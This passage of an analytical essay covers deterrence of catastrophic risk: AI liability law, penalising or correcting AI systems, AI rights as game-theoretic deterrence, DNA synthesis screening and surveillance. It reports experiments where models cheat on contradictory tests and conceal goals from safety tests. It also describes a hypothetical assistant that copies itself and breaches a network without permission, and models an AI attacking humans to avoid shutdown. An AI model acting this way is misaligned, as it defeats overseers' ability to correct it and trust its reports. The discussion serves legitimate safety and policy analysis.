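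Suppose the $100 million firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of a near miss that does $1 million of damage. To make it face the full expected harm of $1 billion a year, a court would have to award $10 billion for each near miss. A firm with $10 billion could pay the whole award, but this one could pay only $100 million, so its expected payment would be $10 million a year. That is 100 times its expected liability for the catastrophe, but only 1 per cent of the expected harm.

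Weil's proposal therefore works much better alongside compulsory insurance, and he combines the two. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk by Weil on a framework of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

American courts might not allow such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual losses, and $10 billion would be 10,000 times the $1 million in the example. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

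Developers might respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that this is a real danger and proposed higher damages for near misses that developers can prevent only by also reducing the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but a court would need to understand the fault very well to apply it. A firm that stands to lose everything over a small accident also has a strong motive to hide the accident.

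Some risks may produce no near misses. Weil writes in *Noema* that an AI system that better understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control, so its developer would have nothing to pay for until it was too late. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he lists this problem as one limit of liability and competitive pressure as another. When one company's progress leads its rivals to take less care, making that company pay for what its rivals do would be neither fair nor practical.

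### AI liability law

Weil's scheme is still a proposal, so people injured by AI systems in the United States mostly have to rely on tort law, the general law of compensation for injuries. *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that software companies still disclaim liability in their terms of service, although courts long ago rejected similar disclaimers for physical products. Those terms bind customers, but strangers hurt in a disaster would never have agreed to them.

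In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported it because he thought differing state liability rules would slow innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, objected that the moratorium would replace the emerging rules with nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to drop the moratorium.

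In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for the injuries that a defective product causes even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive will make it easier for victims to win compensation, but a company still cannot pay more than it has.

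Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments write proper safety rules for advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. His case is good for harms that a developer can pay for, since the developer usually knows more about its own systems than a regulator does. But van der Merwe and his colleagues are right that the rules have to come first for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

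### Threatening an AI system and correcting it

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may cause harm that nobody at its developer chose. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that these agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. It is therefore unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter one.

Unlike a government dealing with a prisoner, the developers of an AI system can delete it, or retrain it to behave differently by adjusting the numbers that determine its behaviour. Deletion incapacitates the system, and retraining works whether or not the system had information about it beforehand. A threat leaves the system unchanged and works only if the system takes the penalty into account when choosing what to do.

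A threat is supposed to prevent the first offence, but a developer usually corrects an AI system after it has misbehaved. If the first offence could be catastrophic, the developer cannot rely on correction. Correction does have an advantage over punishing people, because a developer can replace every copy of a model that it runs, though not copies that others have downloaded or stolen.

A system with goals of its own could also hide what it is doing to avoid being retrained. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that some models conceal unwanted goals during safety tests.

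It may also be hard to know which system to punish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies and AI systems from other companies together connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one approved the connection. Punishing the wrong system would not deter the one responsible. Even the responsible system might lose nothing by being deleted if its only goal was a task that another copy could finish.

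Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by people whom the authorities can identify. The company would hold the money and computing power that the systems need for almost any goal, so a fine would make those goals harder to reach. But like any company, it could be judgment-proof. If it owned $100,000, the AI systems running it would have only $100,000 to lose, however much harm they did.

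### Whether models respond to penalties

Some current AI models take penalties into account, at least on behalf of the people they work for. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy toner for an imaginary company. A regulation required a certified supplier, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed it every time.

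The researchers then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Seven models then obeyed the rule less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4 from 100 to 48. Several of the other falls were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers described an audit as likely and raised the fine to $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash went back to 100 per cent.

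The decision rule predicts this. A $2,400 fine that may never come does not outweigh a certain saving of $2,400, but a $7,200 fine does if the chance of paying it is above a third. The rule does not explain why Gemini 3 Flash obeyed when nobody had mentioned a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

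However, the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment does not show that a model would respond to a penalty imposed on it.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) came closer to testing that. They gave five models 20 programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen in 69 per cent and DeepSeek in 65 per cent.

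In half of the attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97 per cent of attempts without the warning and 75 per cent with it, but the warning made almost no difference to Qwen or DeepSeek. Across all the models, the effect was too uncertain to pass the test Ozer and Nti had set in advance. They later added two models. The warning reduced Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without it.

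In some attempts, Ozer and Nti threatened to shut the model down, as pressure to succeed rather than as a penalty for cheating. The three models that cheated did so in 67 per cent of attempts with the threat and 68 per cent without any pressure. Repeated criticism for failing raised the figure to 86 per cent.

Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced cheating far more than the auditor did. The sentence gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and instructed the model to leave that test failing and explain why. With this addition, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. For current models on simple tasks, clear instructions seem to work much better than the prospect of being caught.

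*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that, in a simulated town of AI agents, penalties did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. However, all the agents used one company's model, and the main offender's instructions had prompted it to cause conflict.

### An AI with nothing to lose

Salib and Goldstein imagine a more capable system than these, an AI that can plan as well as a person and pursues goals that differ from its owner's. Present law treats the AI as property. Its owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals fit better, and the police would help the owner if the AI resisted. Since the AI can already expect people to delete or reprogram it, a legal penalty for attacking them would give it no further reason to hold back.

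In one game-theoretic model of the conflict between humans and an AI, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

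In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would give the AI something to lose, while its owner could still make it work for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein show that whether both sides gain from this depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose the right leaves the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, and no division would give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. People could also take the right away later, so the AI would have reason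 to doubt it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to each side than the 5,000 it could win by attacking. A court could also penalise an AI that had property and future income by taking some of them, and could match the penalty to the offence.

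The calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. Two sides that traded thousands of times a day might meet that condition.

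Even in Salib and Goldstein's final version of the game, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking first. They acknowledge this and suggest granting the rights early to show that people intend to cooperate. They also accept that the rights would be useless with an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

An AI that humans can still control might use its rights to become too powerful to control. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve their own abilities without human supervision. They would base the penalties on how much an offence helped the AI move towards uncontrollable power, since the offence might do no immediate harm.

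*We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake because people would no longer be allowed to shut them down. The article replies that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override the rights of AIs that have tried to seize power. Deterrence could still work as long as people respected the rights of well-behaved AIs, because an AI that expected to lose its rights however it behaved would again have nothing to lose. But an AI that hid its intentions would look well behaved until it attacked.

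Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have suggested training AI systems to obey the law for its own sake. A system with that motive would obey even if it had nothing to lose from a penalty. But if the training failed, the developer might find out only when the system broke the law.

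## Acting before the harm

Courts normally act after somebody has caused harm, but a government can step in earlier. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods by when they take effect. A government can prevent an act, for example by fencing in a reservoir so nobody can pollute it. It can punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can wait for the harm, as when a court makes a careless driver pay for an injury.

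### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the public would be better off if he didn't do it. If a court fines him only when harm follows, he pays one time in ten. The fine then has to be at least 500 to outweigh his gain, and it cannot deter him if he owns less than that. If the government instead always fines him 100 for the act itself, whether or not harm follows, the fine deters him as long as he owns at least 50.

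The difference grows as the harm becomes rarer and larger. If the same expected harm of 100 came from a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, a penalty for harm would deter only people who owned at least 50,000. A penalty for the act would still deter anyone who owned at least 50.

Act-based penalties are therefore a good way to deter companies that could never pay for a catastrophe. The $100 million firm in the earlier example would not spend $1 million on a precaution that halved its risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, because a court could never take more than the firm owned. The firm would pay for the precaution if leaving it out were certain to bring a fine of slightly over $1 million.

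All this assumes that inspectors notice every dangerous act. If they notice one in five, the person in Shavell's example needs assets of at least 250 for the penalty to deter him. If they notice fewer than one in ten, the government would do better to wait for the harm and punish him then, provided the police can always trace it to him.

Governments also have to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they punished all carelessness that might cause an accident, instead of only carelessness that did. Harm is good evidence that an act was dangerous, and a society can wait for that evidence when the danger is an icy pavement or bad driving, but not when it is the loss of a city.

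### Attempts and possession

Criminal law already punishes some acts that hurt nobody. Shooting at someone and missing is a crime, and so, in many places, is carrying certain concealed weapons. Shavell argues that the law does this because criminals often escape and seldom own much, so penalties for completed harm alone would deter too few of them.

Punishing failed attempts can deter even a committed attacker. Take the ideologue from the earlier example, who values the result at 150 and would count life in prison as a loss of 100. Suppose he is sure the police will catch him, but gives his attack only a 10 per cent chance of success. If the law punished only successful attacks, he would expect to gain 15 and lose 10, so he would try. If it punished failed attempts just as heavily, he would expect to lose 100 for the same gain of 15, so he would not.

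Laws against possessing dangerous materials apply earlier still. Shavell notes that the law usually leaves people alone if they have barely begun an attempt or are carrying only a pocket knife, because the expected harm is too small. For weapons of mass killing, the expected harm can be large even at an early stage. A step with a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a million deaths causes 100 deaths on average, so a government can reasonably ban it at a much earlier stage than it would act against someone with a knife.

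These penalties still do not deter a person who would accept any penalty. A ban on possession is useful against him mainly because it gives the police legal grounds to seize the materials and lock him up, but they have to find him first. A physical barrier such as Shavell's fence works even if nobody knows the person exists.

Barriers of this kind can lower M (the number of people with the means), r (the fraction of them who would try regardless of the penalty) or q (the chance that an attempt succeeds). Cutting any one of these tenfold cuts the expected number of catastrophes tenfold.

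### Controlling materials and services

Controls on materials lower M. They work well for nuclear weapons because every design needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard. Bostrom calls restricting access a great way to reduce some threats, but it fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and metal are in his story.

Biology lies between these cases. Dangerous organisms exist in nature, but someone who wants to build one from its genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialised companies, though some now make their own on benchtop machines. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

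Screening by DNA companies began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private organisations had written screening software for the companies to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science research funding that recipients buy from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to the US health department page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR).

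The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main rules:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and run all but the shortest orders through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked.
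- The software must report suspicious orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are act-based, since a university can lose its funding for buying harmless DNA from the wrong company. They are a good use of deterrence because universities and suppliers have a great deal to lose. The attacker does not have to fear punishment, because he fails when a company that does fear it refuses his order.

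The policy applies only to people who take federal money, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a grant. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, quotes the American biologist Kevin Esvelt, who hopes the policy will still push companies to screen every customer, making it harder for skilled people working alone to get what they need. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more doubtful because the policy has no force abroad, does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and leaves open other ways of altering an organism. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls it real progress but wonders whether NIST will get the money to enforce it.

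Congress could extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would do this, with audits and tests that imitate an attacker. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of the companies that make the DNA. An American law would also have some effect abroad, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could spread screening around the world without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in Britain,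 the European Union and New Zealand.

Even universal screening would depend on how well the software recognises dangerous DNA. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the DNA for them. Once their makers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work. Google DeepMind has since built a trial watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship.

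Good software is of little use if a company ignores its warnings, so it matters more whether suppliers refuse dangerous orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set four goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and official policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through.

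Suppose screening eventually leaves only one supplier in ten that would fill a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 90 per cent chance of being refused, and the refusal may lead the police to him. If he knows which supplier to pick, screening does not hinder him, so Monrad and colleagues want to keep that information from him. This secrecy conflicts somewhat with the public's interest in knowing which companies are careless.

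If screening stopped nine in ten of the people who could otherwise cause a catastrophe, M would fall tenfold. In the earlier table, a fall from 10 million people to 1 million cut the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 9.5 per cent. That would be a large gain, but the remaining million would still include about one undeterrable person who would try.

### Vetting and two-person rules

Some people need dangerous materials for their work, so controls on materials cannot deny them access. Vetting is meant to lower r among them. Bostrom thinks it would help most in the first few years of a dangerous biological technology, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory could use it. Rejecting a few unsuitable applicants might then remove much of the risk and leave time to prepare other defences.

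American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess whether employees are suitable, and federal agencies vet them as well. Bostrom argues that an attacker can look for a job in a country with laxer rules, and that the vetting still concentrates on access to samples, though information and equipment increasingly matter more.

People can also fall ill after they pass, as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

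A two-person rule protects against someone whom vetting has missed. If firing a weapon requires two people to turn keys too far apart for one person to reach both, nobody can fire it alone. If one officer in a million would fire it without orders, and commanders assign partners at random, both officers would be willing in only about one pair in a trillion. Real pairs are less safe because one officer can deceive or threaten the other.

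A second person who is merely in the room lowers q instead, since she may manage to intervene. Airlines tried this after the Germanwings crash, in which the co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit. Within days, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant would go in whenever a pilot left, as American airlines already required.

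In 2016 the agency let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves whether to keep the rule. In 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped it because they had concluded that it did not make flying safer. Critics argued that the rule kept the armoured door open for longer whenever crew members swapped places and gave many more people a reason to enter the cockpit.

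It is hard to tell whether the airlines were right. A flight attendant would struggle to overpower a pilot but could let the other pilot back in, which might have saved the Germanwings flight. However, the cockpit door is there to stop hijackers, and every extra opening helps them slightly. Suicidal pilots and hijackings are both so rare that a few years of flights with and without the rule could not show which danger is greater.

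Europe later put more effort into the pilots themselves. Since 2021, its rules have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to give them access to a support programme for mental health problems. Such a programme can lower r where a stricter medical examination may not, because it gives a sick pilot less reason to hide the illness.

Vetting and two-person rules both need an organisation that controls who gets access. Neither helps if someone can do the work at home.

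### The High-tech Panopticon

Shavell gives an example of prevention that would be absurdly expensive, a police officer in every car who stops the driver from speeding or making a bad turn. Bostrom describes a similar system covering everything people do, with software doing most of the officers' work.

In this "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.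 Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

He calculates that monitoring everyone alive would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output if it cost about $140 a year per person, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 is what he supposes the price might fall to as cameras, computing and AI get cheaper, not an estimate of the cost when he wrote. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

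Surveillance lowers q by letting the police interrupt attacks, so it can stop people whom no penalty would deter. But it must be almost perfectly reliable if a single successful attack is enough to end civilization. Suppose that 8,000 people each make an attempt that would succeed unless the police stopped it. To keep the chance of any success down to 1 per cent, the police could have only about a one in 800,000 chance of missing each attempt.

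### Eight million false alarms

A government might prefer to find dangerous people before they start preparing anything. Suppose it had a test, perhaps a program that read everyone's messages, that correctly flagged 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. No known method of predicting violence comes near this. Among 8 billion people, of whom 8,000 are dangerous, the results would be:

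| | Dangerous people | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | about 7.99 billion |

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be dangerous, even though the test is very accurate. Harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are dangerous people.

Bostrom considers whether governments might act on such weak evidence by locking up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The test in the table does not meet even that standard, because locking up everyone it flagged would imprison about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. To reduce that to a hundred,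 the test would have to flag only one harmless person in 10,000.

The 80 people it missed would also still be free, and if each could destroy civilization alone, that would be plenty.

A second test could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. An equally accurate test of the 8 million people already flagged would leave about 7,800 dangerous people and 8,000 harmless ones still flagged. But two tests of the same person tend to make the same mistakes. A novelist researching a story about a massacre or a teenager who writes violent jokes might fail both.

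A more basic difficulty is that nobody could check whether the test was this accurate. Checking would require a large group of people already known to be dangerous, and most of the 8,000 have never done anything that would identify them. On the closest existing test, the Need for Chaos questionnaire, 5 per cent of Americans fell into the highest group.

### Watching for preparations

Screening produces fewer false alarms if the authorities watch for an unusual act that an attack requires, instead of for traits that many harmless people share. Suppose an attack requires a controlled item that 50,000 people order each year, and ten of them are planning an attack. Checks with the same error rates as before would flag all or nearly all of the ten plotters and about 50 innocent customers. About one in six of the people flagged would be dangerous, and the police could easily investigate 60 people.

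The test has not improved, but one person in 5,000 in this group is dangerous, compared with one in a million in the whole population, because almost nobody else orders the item.

Watching for acts also lets a supplier refuse or delay a suspicious order without proving what the customer intended. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer loses a few days rather than his freedom. Bostrom mentions a similar, milder alternative to imprisonment, in which governments would only keep weakly suspected people away from the necessary equipment and materials. Watching for acts is also fairer than judging personality, since people can avoid suspicion by not placing such orders but cannot easily change who they are.

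The method depends on the attack requiring an unusual step. Bostrom asks how long preparations for an attack would take, how visible they would be, and whether anyone could tell them apart from behaviour that society wants to allow. DNA orders do fairly well on all three counts. In the easy-nukes story the ingredients are in every home, so a system would have to watch what everyone does. The case for the Panopticon is therefore strongest for technologies that narrower monitoring would miss.

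### The case against mass surveillance

Bostrom says he is not judging whether stronger surveillance would be good overall, and he lists several reasons it might not be. It could protect despots from rebellion. It could let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else, because people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer stay anonymous. People who know that someone is recording everything might become guarded and bland.

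A government could abuse the system long after its founders had gone. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there for a later government that didn't. Bostrom accepts that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

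A dictatorship that could watch everyone all the time might be impossible to overthrow, so the harm could be as irreversible as the catastrophes the surveillance is supposed to prevent. Nobody could credibly threaten to punish its rulers either. To be complete, the surveillance would have to cover every country, including those whose governments are already despotic.

Bostrom's main reply is that a discovery that lets anyone commit mass murder might leave governments only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He adds that building it carefully before a crisis might prevent a much worse system from being built in a panic. To make abuse harder, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use it, and each official might see only the information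 they needed. Nielsen also puts some hope in safeguards and has sketched an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance".

The last argument is plausible, since governments tend to grab powers in emergencies, but it assumes that the careful system would stay careful in a panic. Requiring several bodies to agree applies the two-person rule to governments, and it fails if one party gains control of all of them.

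Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, makes a different objection, that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual in a similar way. If so, expanding surveillance could produce more people who want to destroy the world, which would seem to justify expanding it further.

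In the risk formula, a system that cut q tenfold would not reduce the risk if it also raised r tenfold. Ćirković has little evidence that such a system would raise r by anywhere near that much, and his main example is fictional. Aum Shinrikyo and the Palm Springs bomber both came from democracies. Still, r starts to rise once people resent the system, and making everyone wear a tag around their neck would give a great many people a reason to resent it.

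He suggests two alternatives, which he presents more as additions to Bostrom's proposals than as criticisms of them. One is to lower r by winning people back from extreme views and resisting totalitarian movements. This could gain some time, but by Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual, not much once a technology had spread.

The other is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can see which ones are dangerous and avoid them. If that worked, M would never rise. Ćirković compares the map-maker to a good car mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail without memorising all of them. But a mechanic learns this from cars that have already broken down, and we have no records from civilizations destroyed by their own inventions. Publishing the map would also be dangerous. Nielsen worries that for some destructive technologies,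 knowing that they are possible may be almost enough to produce them. A map-maker who found one would face Szilard's dilemma in Bostrom's story, because any warning would spread the idea.

### Defences that limit the damage

Vaccines, air filters and well-prepared hospitals can keep an attack from becoming a catastrophe. They lower q if success means causing a catastrophe rather than just carrying out an attack. They also create no risk of false accusations, and a dictator could do little to abuse them.

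Many protective measures are worth having even if no attack comes. Gronvall, who considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help against any pandemic, natural or man-made. Bostrom also favours faster work on protective technologies, including air filtration and outbreak monitoring.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with early detection, attribution, emergency response and recovery. The title suggests that being well prepared will discourage attacks. Preparation is more likely to deter a hostile government than someone with nothing to lose, but it would save lives in either case.

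Whether a weapon can destroy a civilization depends partly on how vulnerable that civilization is. Nielsen gives the example of a disease, which can cause a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it. A society can therefore remove some of its vulnerabilities without removing the technology that exposed them. But Bostrom notes that there may be no protective technology against nuclear explosions. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, survivors could spread out and dig shelters, but they could not protect a city the way a vaccine protects people from disease.

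Markets also tend to undersupply this kind of protection, as Nielsen points out, because much of the benefit of stopping an outbreak goes to people who never paid for it. Governments can pay instead, but they have to keep paying through decades in which nothing happens.

Partial measures can achieve together what none could alone, because their effects multiply. In the earlier case, 10 million people have the means and the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent. If screening cut M tenfold, vetting and mental health care halved r, and vaccines and hospitals cut q tenfold, the chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Those reductions are invented, and the result is too optimistic if people who get past one barrier are also more likely to get past the others. A trained biologist with a respectable job, for example, could probably pass the customer checks and the vetting, and might know which diseases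 the vaccines did not cover.
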